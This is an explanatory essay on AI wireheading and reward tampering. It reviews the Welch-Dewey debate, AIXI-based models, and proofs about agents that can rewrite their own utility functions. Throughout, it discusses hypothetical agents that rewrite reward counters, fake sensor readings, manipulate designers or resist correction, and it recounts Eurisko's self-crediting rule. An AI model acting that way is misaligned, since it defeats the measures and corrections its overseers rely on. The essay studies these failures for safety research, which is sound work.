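# Can wireheading be avoided by changing an agent's goal, or only by limiting what the agent can do?

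## What wireheading is, and the two proposed remedies

An agent wireheads when it raises its own score by interfering with whatever produces the score, instead of achieving what the score stands for. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the word to 1950s experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire into their own brains. Computer scientists adopted the term for machines that work to increase a number.

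A machine that wireheaded and then fell idle would be useless but mostly harmless. *What is wireheading*, an introductory page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a worse case, in which a powerful system acts to prevent anyone from stopping it. Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. One changes what the agent aims at, so that wireheading no longer looks worthwhile. The other limits what the agent can do or find out.

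### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a chess program, a robot, or a language model with access to a computer. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given what it has seen so far. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that most of this debate comes from, the agent receives a number called the reward at each step, and its designers build or train it to accumulate as much reward as it can. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent compares them by expected value, which it calculates by multiplying each possible outcome's score by its probability and adding the results. An action that earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 5.

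A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each possible history or state of the world. An agent receives reward, but it applies a utility function itself when it compares plans. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* relies on this contrast when it sets aside reinforcement learners, which may hijack their own reward, and considers future systems whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". "Measure" is the general term for whatever computes the number that an agent works to increase. It covers utility functions, reward signals, and test suites that mark a program as passing or failing.

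Many of the theoretical results concern AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that could have generated what it has seen, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists study it because its failures cannot come from a lack of intelligence. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) point out in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that the model separates the agent from the world, and that this separation disappears once the agent is built, because its memory and reward signal are then physical things that its own actions can affect. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* accordingly predicts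 that AIXI would eventually degenerate into "reward hijacking".

### What counts as wireheading

An agent can get a high score without doing its job in two ways. It can tamper with the measure, as a cleaning robot rewarded for observing less dirt would do if it found the memory address that holds the reward and wrote in the largest possible value. It can also exploit a flaw in scoring that works as its programmers wrote it. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game did this by circling one spot, which let it collect points indefinitely without ever finishing the race. Majha and colleagues use both examples, and call the robot's behaviour wireheading and the boat's specification gaming.

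Reward hacking is the usual name for the wider class that includes both breaking a stand-in for the true reward and exploiting its weak spots. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimising an imperfect stand-in in a way that leads to poor performance by the true reward. The definition does not distinguish between the two cases.

The line between wireheading and ordinary reward hacking is disputed. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a weather-controlling AI whose task is to raise air pressure. He calls it wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who decide its reward, or builds small domes over the world's barometers and pumps air into them. He does not call it wireheading if the AI floods the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, although the result is a disaster. For Armstrong,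 an agent wireheads when it seizes a *narrow* channel that people meant as a measurement of something much larger. The carbon dioxide case doesn't qualify because it changes the whole atmosphere, which is as large as the goal itself.

Armstrong accepts that the test leaves a grey area. It counts a dome over one barometer as wireheading but not a dome over the planet, and somebody could enlarge the small domes until they merged. The result also depends on what the designers wanted, since seizing the score is success if they cared only about the score. Armstrong doubts that the boat race is wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what the game involves. The same circling inside a rich simulation of a city would come closer.

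Tom Everitt, then a researcher at DeepMind, replied that he had moved away from the word and preferred "tampering", specifying in each case what is tampered with. Leo Gao, in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, keeps the word but reserves it for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. The table compares the three usages. Some entries apply an author's definition to a case the author did not discuss.

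| What the agent does | Armstrong | Everitt and colleagues | Gao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a high number into its reward counter | Wireheading | Reward function tampering | Wireheading |
| Rewrites the program that computes the reward | Wireheading | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
| Fakes the sensor readings that the program uses | Wireheading | Input tampering | Input tampering |
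| Circles for points in the boat race | Probably not wireheading | Gaming, outside tampering | Specification gaming |

Recent work uses the term just as inconsistently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the part of reward hacking that involves "tampering with the observation channel", which is close to the opposite of Gao's choice. Armstrong's broad sense is the useful one for comparing remedies, because an agent that defeats its barometers has escaped its task just as much as one that edits its counter.

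The distinction matters because a reward function that matched people's real goals would not cure every kind of reward hacking, although one commenter under Armstrong's post assumed it would. Such a function would have no flaw to exploit, but an agent might still gain by replacing it or feeding it false data. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* therefore prescribes better-specified objectives for failures like the boat race and, for wireheading, an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

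### Where an agent can interfere

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the most careful map of the points of attack. They distinguish these:

- **The function that computes the score.** Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug through which a particular sequence of moves runs arbitrary code. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly.
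- **The observations fed into the function.** A self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. At the extreme stands the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent set its own observations to anything it likes.
- **The human feedback that shapes the function.** An agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, and works out how to send itself an update under which everything earns full marks.

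The car and the wireless update are hypothetical. The Super Mario bug is real, but an agent's use of it is hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering, because the function ends up wrong either way. It still deserves separate treatment, because the agent is interfering with a person's judgement and how that judgement reaches the machine.

Fixing one weak point can leave others open to tampering. If engineers lock the weather machine's scoring program on a computer it cannot reach, it can still tamper with the barometers, which are outdoors. If they instead change its goal so that it judges every plan by its current scoring rule, it gains nothing by rewriting that rule. But if the rule rewards high barometer readings, a plan to put domes over the barometers still gets an excellent score.

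A scoring rule based on everything the agent has ever seen and done can in principle withhold reward for faked readings. But Everitt and colleagues observe that such a rule does not protect against its own replacement, because the old rule cannot penalise the agent once a new one is in force.

An agent that judges the future by its current goal may have reason to avoid people whose feedback it expects to change that goal, since its corrected successor would pursue something else. The more effectively the agent protects its goal from accidental changes, the more it may resist correction. This resistance is tolerable if the goal was right from the start but dangerous if it was not. Everitt and colleagues propose a set of design principles for different points of attack, rather than one general solution, and designers can combine many of them.

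### Option, motive and knowledge

For an agent to tamper deliberately, it needs an option, a motive and knowledge. It has the option if some course of action open to it would alter the measure. It has a motive if the result would rank higher by the standard it uses to choose. And it has the knowledge if it can find that course of action and foresee where it leads. (An agent can also stumble on tampering by trial and error and then repeat it, which takes much less understanding.)

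Everitt and colleagues include the first two conditions in their central concept, the "instrumental goal". An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an outcome when it can cause that outcome and the outcome would raise the reward the agent observes. They add that such goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them.

Majha and colleagues ran a small simulation in which the opportunity and incentive to wirehead stayed the same but the agents' knowledge of the opportunity varied. They placed computable approximations of AIXI in grid worlds between 7 and 20 squares on a side. The agent could look for a dispenser that gave reward, or step on a blue tile that replaced its reward signal with the largest number the software allowed, about 10 to the power of 16. Stepping on the tile was plainly the better move for a reward maximiser, but agents with limited computing power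 did not always identify the opportunity. When the researchers made them plan far enough ahead, they wireheaded consistently.

So good behaviour alone does not reveal which condition is missing. In a 2009 newsgroup thread, *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, two amateurs, Tim Tyler and Curt Welch, argued over why most people do not wirehead. Tyler took human brains to be large reinforcement-learning systems and cited people who decline cocaine as evidence that some such systems come to care about things other than their own reward. Welch answered that nobody has ever had a proper chance to wirehead, because people cannot operate on their own brains, drugs wear off, and hardly anyone understands what kind of machine a person is. Tyler was arguing that people lack the motive, while Welch was arguing that they lack the option and the knowledge, and both explanations fit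 the fact that most people do not wirehead. *How likely is wireheading*, an essay on the same question, makes a similar distinction for agents in general: some may not be intelligent enough to know how to fake their reward, and others may be intelligent enough to see that faking it would defeat what they now value.

Research on trained systems has the same gap. AIXI has a motive to wirehead because it is defined to maximise reward. A trained system may not have that motive, since training with reward need not produce a policy that aims at reward, as Gao notes. Experimenters usually supply the incentive themselves. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes that in earlier work, exploiting the reward channel was mostly the best strategy under the reward used, so the open question was whether agents would find the exploit. Such results show whether agents find it, but give little evidence about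 whether a different goal would have removed the incentive to use it.

### The two remedies

One remedy is to change the form of the agent's goal so that it has no motive to wirehead. The other is to restrict the agent, by putting the measure used to score it out of reach or by limiting how far ahead it plans or what it understands about its own scoring.

The case for changing the goal begins with how an agent compares futures. A plain reward maximiser ranks futures by how much reward it will receive, so it favours one in which it has rigged the counter. A current-utility agent ranks them by the utility function it has now. If it values clean rooms and considers reprogramming itself to enjoy dirt, it predicts that the rooms will be dirty and rejects the plan. Greater intelligence only makes that prediction more accurate. Bill Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility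 Functions*, adds that the utility function should apply to the agent's model of the world and not to its raw observations, so that the agent gains nothing by covering a camera. Barriers, by contrast, weaken as the agent becomes more capable. Tyler objected to fitting a robot with pain sensors because it would disable them or hire another agent to do the surgery. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligent system to break into a hidden reward function, reach it through a third party, or manipulate the designers who hid it. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to hold indefinitely, whereas a design that removes the incentive to tamper is, under their stated assumptions, robust to tampering however capable the agent becomes.

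One reason to restrict what an agent can do is that changing its goal may not be enough. In a 2011 thread on a paper about learned goals, Curt Welch argued that some piece of hardware must calculate whatever an agent values, and that a clever enough agent will notice it could modify that hardware. Goals that people teach by example have a further weakness. According to *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, an agent that receives a large reward when the world is satisfactory may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied people, and no observation can prove it wrong. Restriction does not require anyone to solve these problems, because an agent cannot corrupt a grader it cannot touch, whatever its goal. Engineers can also check an agent's access more easily than its goal. Restriction has worked at modest levels of ability. When Eurisko, a discovery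 program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s, began to corrupt its own evaluation rules, Lenat moved the code for those rules out of its reach. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with showing that nobody can prevent reward hacking without restricting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation. That result lends restriction only partial support, because it concerns imperfect measures in general, and limits on an agent's behaviour more than on its physical access. Welch himself did not think that barriers would settle the matter. He called it an arms race, in which the work-arounds have to keep ahead of the agent's growing intelligence.

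## The argument that every goal must be computed somewhere

Curt Welch claimed that some piece of hardware must calculate whatever an agent values. He was responding to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), after Tyler recommended a draft of it to a newsgroup on 25 April 2011. Welch posted his criticism the same day. If Welch was right, no choice of goal can remove the incentive to wirehead, and wireheading can be avoided only by limiting what the agent can do. Dewey disagreed and replied to Welch.

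### Dewey's alternatives to reward

Dewey wanted to know which kinds of agent would still act as intended after improving themselves many times. He started from AIXI and argued in an appendix that very intelligent reward maximisers would behave badly, because they have a reason to predict and manipulate whatever sends their rewards.

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser receives no reward. Its designers give it a utility function U, and it uses U to score the possible histories of its own actions and observations. Suppose that h is one such history, running up to the last moment the agent cares about, and that o is an outcome, meaning the overall effect of everything the agent has done. The score of the history is then:

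*expected utility of h = the sum, over all outcomes o, of U(o) × P(o given h)*

The agent works out how likely each available action is to lead to each history, and takes the action with the best expected score.

Since people may be unable to write down the right U, Dewey also described value learners, which start with many candidate utility functions and learn from experience which is likely to be correct. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone whose correct utility function depends on whether its customer is at home or at work. The drone does not know which, so it should update its utility function when it finds out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to predict the output of a reward function it cannot see into. Dewey's agent instead relies on human-written assumptions about what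 counts as evidence for one utility function over another.

Dewey's central claim was that, given the chance, a reward maximiser will take control of the source of its reward, but a utility maximiser is unlikely to tamper with its utility function.

### Welch's argument

Welch agreed with Dewey about reward maximisers, but denied that the other designs were any different. His argument has four premises:

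1. Anyone who builds an agent that maximises expected value must put hardware in it that calculates the value.
2. Such an agent amounts to two machines, a calculator and a chooser that picks actions to maximise the calculator's output.
3. The calculator is part of the world, whether or not its designers call it part of the agent, and a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it can alter it.
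4. A sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser that can alter the source of its reward will do so, as Dewey himself had argued.

Welch concluded that Dewey's appendix applies to Dewey's own designs, because they only rename the reward function. The part of the agent that chooses actions depends on the part that calculates utility, just as a reward maximiser depends on whoever rewards it. If the part that chooses is clever enough, it will therefore try to take control of the part that calculates.

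The charge of renaming is partly justified. Welch pointed out that an agent knows nothing beyond its own history, so the talk of outcomes adds nothing. U and the probabilities combine into a single function that turns histories into numbers, and the designer has to supply that function just as the designer of a reward maximiser has to supply rewards. Tyler gave an example to show that a difference remained. An agent has tried actions D and E twice each, receiving a reward of 1 each time for D and 3 each time for E. A reward maximiser would probably choose E next, while a designer could write a utility function that favours D. Welch replied that the designer also controls the rewards, and that a designer who wants D should give a smaller reward for E.

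Bill Hibbard, who had joined the discussion of the draft, put the same point mathematically. He said that any observation-utility maximiser would behave identically to a reward maximiser that gets nothing until the final step and then gets a reward equal to the expected utility of its whole history. Dewey objected that rewards come from the environment, so nobody can set their values by writing an equation.

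Dewey's objection holds when wireheading is possible. As long as the reward that arrives equals the formula's value, the two agents act alike, and it makes little difference what they are called. (*Embedded Agency* notes that some authors count observation-utility agents as reinforcement learners in a broader sense.) But if some action would make the arriving reward larger than the formula's value, only the reward maximiser has a reason to take it. Such an action is tampering, so Hibbard's equivalence fails in this case.

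### What the agent is maximising

Dewey's direct answer to Welch was that an agent with utility function U tries to bring about futures that score highly according to U, not futures in which it *assigns* a high score. Unlike a reward maximiser, which tries to increase the rewards it will be given, a utility maximiser judges future outcomes with the function it has now. Dewey accepted that the agent might be able to alter this function, but asked why it would want to, since changing U does not make the world better by the standard of U. The exception is an agent whose utility function directly values futures in which it has altered itself.

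Yudkowsky had given this answer ten years earlier. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) attacked what he called the wirehead fallacy, the belief that whichever piece of code signals success must become the system's real goal. One of his replies is that this belief leads to a regress. A mind might keep a count of the goals it has achieved, decide that its real goal is a bigger count, and consume whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers. If it can mistake the count for success, Yudkowsky asks, why would it not then mistake its belief about the count for the count? This reply is not decisive, because the regress could stop at whatever quantity the machine compares when it picks an action, which is what Welch had in mind.

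Yudkowsky's better reply is the one Dewey later gave. An AI would judge a possible future by its present goals, not by the goals it would have in that future. If it imagined its goal system breaking down and flooding it with pleasure, it would therefore see a malfunction. Yudkowsky still wanted the AI to be able to accept that a later version of itself might have better goals, provided the change had a cause it recognised as valid, a condition wireheading would not meet.

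Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, reached a similar conclusion from economics. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to express their goals as utility functions unless something counteracts this tendency. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, gives the example of a machine meant to play both chess and checkers. Whenever it acts, it has to decide how much each game matters, and a utility function records the answer. Omohundro argued that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification and the mechanisms that measure their utility from corruption, though he discussed exceptions that would want to modify their utility functions.

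An agent can have a reason for one of Omohundro's two kinds of protection but not the other. An agent that judges plans by its present utility function has a reason to protect that function, but it has a reason to keep its instruments accurate only if the function depends on what they measure rather than on their readings. A weather machine that values high barometer readings, for example, has no reason to keep its barometer accurate.

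### Where Welch's argument fails

Premises 1 and 3 are true. A built agent contains hardware that calculates value, and that hardware is as open to interference as any other. Premise 2 is the problem, because "maximise the calculator's output" can mean two things. The chooser could have the calculator score every available plan and then take the plan with the highest score, or it could look for plans that will cause the calculator to produce a high number later.

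Welch's conclusion follows only if the chooser aims for high numbers later, since only then is rigging the calculator a good plan. Dewey's agent instead picks the plan that its current calculator scores highest. When it considers rewriting its calculator overnight, the current calculator scores that plan using a prediction of what the world will be like afterwards. The rewritten calculator would produce an enormous number tomorrow, but that number doesn't affect the decision.

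A tenant who compares flats with a spreadsheet is in much the same position. The spreadsheet does all the arithmetic, and the tenant could type a lower rent into any cell. The tenant has no reason to, because the choice is about the actual rent, which editing the spreadsheet would not change.

Yudkowsky makes this point by separating the content of a goal from its representation in memory. It is circular to say that you care about hamburgers because you would otherwise end up with fewer hamburgers, but someone can refuse a lobotomy because he values his intelligence without arguing in a circle. His frontal lobes help him make that decision, but his reasoning isn't about them. In the same way, an AI can protect the memory that stores its goals because that memory helps it achieve them.

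So Welch showed that tampering will always be possible, but not that every agent will have a motive to tamper. He is right that the wirehead problem is "always on the table" if he means that the hardware can always be changed, whether by accident, by an outsider or by an agent with the wrong sort of goal.

### Agents that do not look ahead

Dewey's answer assumes that the agent forecasts possible futures and applies its utility function to them. Welch doubted that any practical machine would work this way, because the real world is too hard to predict. His example was TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. As he described it, a neural network looks at the board and estimates the chance of winning. After each game, the program adjusts its estimates for the positions it passed through, moving them towards 1 if it won and towards 0 if it lost. After millions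 of games, its estimates are good enough to choose moves without searching through possible futures. Welch thought that brains also work mostly by looking up habits that experience has rewarded. Tyler disagreed. He argued that an agent usually can't predict its reward without first predicting its circumstances, and that this is why brains simulate the world.

Their disagreement matters more to the choice of remedy than the one about names. Dewey's answer does not protect a machine of the kind Welch described, because such a machine never uses its present utility function to evaluate a future in which that function has changed. If it happens to tamper and this raises its reward, training will make it more likely to tamper again. Yudkowsky describes something similar in people, whose choices are decided by the *anticipation* of pleasure. The pleasure itself comes too late to affect the choice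 that led to it, but it often affects the next one.

Eurisko, the discovery program whose evaluation code Douglas Lenat had to seal off, shows that wireheading takes little foresight. Eurisko scored each of its rules for usefulness, and one rule's score rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat's team found that whenever another part of the program produced a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rule scored highly because it was credited with other rules' work, and neither it nor Eurisko had to predict that this would raise its score.

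Yudkowsky accepted that sealing off the goal system worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term. He expected a moderately mature AI to recognise that tampering with its goal system would have bad results. Until an AI could predict the effects of changing its goal system, he wanted it to make no such changes, though he thought the ban could loosen as its predictions improved. Whether changing the goal prevents wireheading therefore depends on how well the agent can foresee consequences, and less capable agents need some restriction in the meantime.

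### The prime counter

A planning agent with a fixed utility function can still wirehead if the function refers to the wrong thing. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler imagines a superintelligence meant to find as many prime numbers as possible. Its utility function refers to a counter of the primes it has found, and the agent notices that it can increase the counter without testing any numbers.

Suppose that the counter starts at zero and that the agent has time for only one of two plans. It can search honestly and find 1,000 primes, which brings the counter to 1,000. Or it can write 1,000,000 into the counter and find none. What it does depends on what it maximises:

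- **Future reward.** A scoring program reads the counter and sends the agent that number as its reward. Searching earns 1,000 and writing earns 1,000,000, so the agent writes.
- **The counter's value.** The agent receives no reward, and its present utility function is whatever number the counter will hold. Searching again scores 1,000 and writing scores 1,000,000, so this agent also writes.
- **Primes actually found.** Searching scores 1,000. Writing scores 0, because it produces no primes, so the agent searches.

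With only these two plans available, the reward maximiser and the agent that values the counter make the same choice, as Welch would expect. They choose differently if each can also rewrite the program that calculates its score, so that the program always outputs 1,000,000,000. This third plan finds no primes and leaves the counter at zero.

| What the agent maximises | Search for primes | Write in the counter | Rewrite the scoring program | Choice |
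|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future reward | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | Rewrite the program |
| The counter's value | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | Write in the counter |
| Primes actually found | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Search |

The agent that values the counter behaves just as Dewey said a utility maximiser would. It judges every plan by its present function, and it refuses to replace that function because doing so would leave the counter at zero. It still wireheads, because judging futures by the present function removes the incentive to rewrite the function but not the incentive to fake whatever the function refers to.

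Suppose, with the same numbers, that engineers protect the counter, that an attempt to break in succeeds with probability p, and that a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing. For an agent that values the counter, an attempt has an expected value of p × 1,000,000, which is more than the 1,000 it gets from searching whenever p is above one in a thousand. If the counter can hold a billion, the threshold falls to one in a million. The larger the number the agent could write, the more reliable the barrier must be to make searching the better choice. An agent that values primes actually found gains nothing from breaking in, however weak the barrier.

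### What remains of Welch's case

Knowing that an agent is a utility maximiser is not enough to predict whether it will wirehead. Dewey wrote in his draft that it would be convenient to show that all observation-utility maximisers share some characteristic behaviour, but that this is impossible because *any* agent can take that form. For any agent A, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to a history in which every action is the one A would have taken, and 0 to every other history. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly like A.

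If A is a machine that seizes its own reward signal, the construction yields a utility maximiser that does the same. One critic complained that such an agent is a utility maximiser in name only, since it works out what A would do, labels that action with a 1 and then does it. That is a fair complaint about the engineering, but it also shows how little an agent has to do to count as a utility maximiser. Tyler concluded, more hopefully, that if any agent can avoid wireheading, some observation-utility maximiser can. An agent's protection comes from the content of its utility function, which designers still have to get right.

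According to Tyler, an agent that resists wireheading must evaluate changes to its goal system by its current goals, and those goals must accurately represent the state it is supposed to produce. He thought the main difficulty was getting the goals right. His example is a superintelligence whose job is to cool the planet. If its designers connect it to thermometers and tell it to minimise the readings, it may find that the best plan is to put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. He asked how anyone could tell the machine to lower the temperature itself and not some proxy for it.

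Tyler put the same question to Dewey and added that fake utility was the more obvious danger for a utility maximiser. Dewey conceded that his account of wireheading was clearly unconvincing and needed clarification. Tyler's own answer was that the agent would need a sophisticated understanding of its goal, including what temperature means and how people measure it.

This is usually harder than it is for the prime counter. Whether a number is prime does not depend on what any counter holds, and a programmer can write an exact test for it. Temperature is harder because a machine can learn about it only through instruments. A critic in a later discussion argued that a utility function only receives a description of the world, so a capable maximiser will end up tampering with the description. But that argument has the same weakness as Welch's second premise. If the agent scores plans now by applying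 its utility function to the world it predicts, a plan to doctor the thermometers scores badly because the agent predicts that the planet will stay hot. The plan scores well only if the agent scores the description it will have later. Designers can avoid that mistake in principle, but they need an agent whose model of the world represents the planet's temperature separately from the readings, and a utility function that picks out the right part of the model.

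Value learners are meant to help when nobody can write the utility function down, but they lose part of the protection that Dewey claimed for a fixed one. *Value learners & wireheading* describes an agent that scores each possible future with the mix of utility functions it would believe in *if that future came about*. The agent has to do this to learn at all, since the sandwich drone must be able to plan on finding out where its customer is. But an agent that can influence the evidence may prefer a future in which the evidence points to a goal that is easy to satisfy. Welch, who considered value learning the most important idea in the paper, saw a version of this problem. He suggested putting sensors in people's brains and having robots maximise the combined reward signals, then noted that the robots could wirehead by blocking the signals or sending themselves fake ones.

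Yampolskiy reviewed the debate two years later and concluded that, although many people believed otherwise, wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. *Embedded Agency* gives Dewey more credit, observing that a reinforcement learner keeps working against one safeguard after another and that switching to an observation-utility agent removes this problem. But it finds a related problem in agents that learn what people want. If a drug could make people's preferences easier to satisfy, such an agent might have a reason to give it to them. It would then be tampering with the people it was learning from instead of its own calculator. "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked," the paper warns. It describes the designers' task as pointing an agent at human values without giving it a reason to change the place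 where those values are stored.

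## Proofs about agents that can rewrite their own goals

Dewey told Welch that an agent with a utility function has no reason to change it. Other researchers have examined that claim by building mathematical models in which an agent can replace its own goal, and proving what the agent would do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give the fullest results in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They use "wireheading" only for agents that subvert evidence or reward from outside, and treat a rewritten goal as a related problem. But a utility function also measures how well the agent is doing, so an agent that swaps a demanding one for an easy one raises its score without achieving anything.

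### Earlier models

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to *Gödel Machines*, the program starts with axioms about its hardware, its code and its utility function. A built-in searcher goes through possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite would be useful and that it is not worth searching longer for a better one. Schmidhuber's later overview of AI research, *2006* (2007), adds that a rewrite may even destroy the searcher. Since the axioms contain the current utility function, the program can adopt a new goal only if it proves that the change is useful by the standard of its current goal.

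*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof. Such an agent may approve obviously bad changes if its methods for reasoning about its successor are so powerful that they lead to contradictions, but it cannot approve obviously good changes if those methods are too weak.

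Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, modelled agents that resemble AIXI but can modify their own code, in a world that can read the code but not change it. They compared agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge, and introduced a test called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get otherwise, if it makes itself able to take only one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and this is not a mistake by its own standard if it values only reward and the reward really arrives.

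In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved that an agent will not rewrite itself if it evaluates possible rewrites with its current utility function. His proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent rewrites itself only when doing so is a strict improvement.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent then receives an observation. A utility function gives every history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores over time, multiplying by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay.

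Let h be the history before action a, and h′ the history after it. The present utility function is uₜ and the one that the agent installs is uₜ₊₁. The present policy is π, and the policy that the rewritten agent will follow is πₜ₊₁. E stands for expected value. Q is the value of taking the action, and V is the value of carrying on from h′ under a given policy, which the agent works out by the same rule. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ only in the function that scores the future and the policy that the agent expects to follow:

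- **Hedonistic:** Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]. The agent scores each step with whatever function it will have by then.
- **Ignorant:** Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ Vₜ(h′, π) ]. The agent scores every later step with its present function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- **Realistic:** Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ Vₜ(h′, πₜ₊₁) ]. The agent also scores every later step with its present function, but it predicts that the rewritten agent will choose the actions.

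The subscript in Vₜ means that the agent keeps using uₜ however far ahead it looks. An agent like AIXI would typically be ignorant in this sense, because its designers modelled it as separate from the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never considers that the game could alter the player.

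### One offer, three agents

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that a certain command will replace its utility function with one that returns 1 for everything.

Suppose that two moves remain, the original function scores a strong move at 0.8 and a weak one at 0.2, and there is no discounting. The agent plays a strong first move and chooses whether to send the command with it. If it doesn't send the command, it will look for another strong move. If it does, it will rate all second moves equally and have no reason to look for a strong one. Assume that it then plays a weak one.

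| Agent | Value of declining | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | Declines |

Any agent that accepts ends up with 1 under the original function. The ignorant agent does not predict this, because it expects to play the second move as well as before. The hedonistic agent may know that it will play worse chess, but it scores the weak move with the function it will have by then, which gives the maximum score.

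More foresight would therefore help the ignorant agent but not the hedonistic one. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent still installs the constant function even when it correctly predicts its own later behaviour.

Not everyone who worked on the problem thought that judging by the present function was the obvious choice. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch compared three variants of AIXI with changeable goals. The first judges by its present function as if it will keep that function for ever. This looked unsatisfactory because the agent plans for opportunities that its later self will predictably pass up. The second judges everything by the function it will have at the end, and would wirehead whenever it could. Heinisch provisionally favoured the third, which maximises the utility it will experience at each step and is close to the hedonistic agent. It takes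 the Simpleton Gambit unless the immediate loss outweighs all the later bliss, so it usually accepts if its future is long enough. A commenter then proposed a fourth design, which is the realistic agent. It scores the future by its present function while knowing that its later self will choose by a different one, and it turns the gambit down.

### Why the theorems hold

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, they show that always installing the constant function is an optimal policy. No utility function can return more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The constant function achieves that total after any history, whatever the agent does. Once it has installed the function, the agent may not care whether anyone shuts it down, or it may care only about surviving to keep receiving maximum utility.

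They show that, for the ignorant agent, two policies have exactly the same value if they differ only in the rewrite they make. The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world don't depend on rewrites, and it expects to keep following its current policy, so the rewrite doesn't enter the calculation of value. The agent therefore has no motive either to wreck its own goal or to avoid wrecking it.

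The theorem about the realistic agent shows that if the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, then every policy it later adopts by modifying itself will choose equally good actions, by that same function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose that the policy in force is optimal but installs a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so the flaw lowers the expected value of installing that successor, and keeping the original policy would have been worth more. The policy in force therefore did not choose optimally, which contradicts the assumption. So the successor is optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor.

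Under the theorem, a realistic agent may still replace its code with a faster version that behaves just as well. In the chess example, it would be indifferent to adopting the constant function if it knew that its successor would happen to play the strong move.

Hibbard showed only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, and Everitt and colleagues point out that the same is true of ignorant agents. In the table, the ignorant agent's two options tie at 1.6, so a rule to modify itself only for a strict improvement would keep it safe. This rule is fragile outside the model, where a single action can both achieve something and damage the agent. One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Suppose that sending the command also improved the first move from 0.8 to 0.81. The ignorant agent would then value accepting at 1.61 and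 send the command, while the realistic agent would value accepting at 1.01 and still refuse.

These results are unusually strong support for changing the goal, because the modeled agent is more capable than a real one would be. It can make any rewrite at any time and knows what each one leads to, yet the realistic agent has no motive to use this ability. Restricting what an agent understands is not enough, since the ignorant agent doesn't know that it can change itself but can still do so by accident. Limiting which changes the agent can make works better. If the only utility function available to the agent is the one it already has, all three agents become ordinary agents with fixed goals, for as long as the limit holds.

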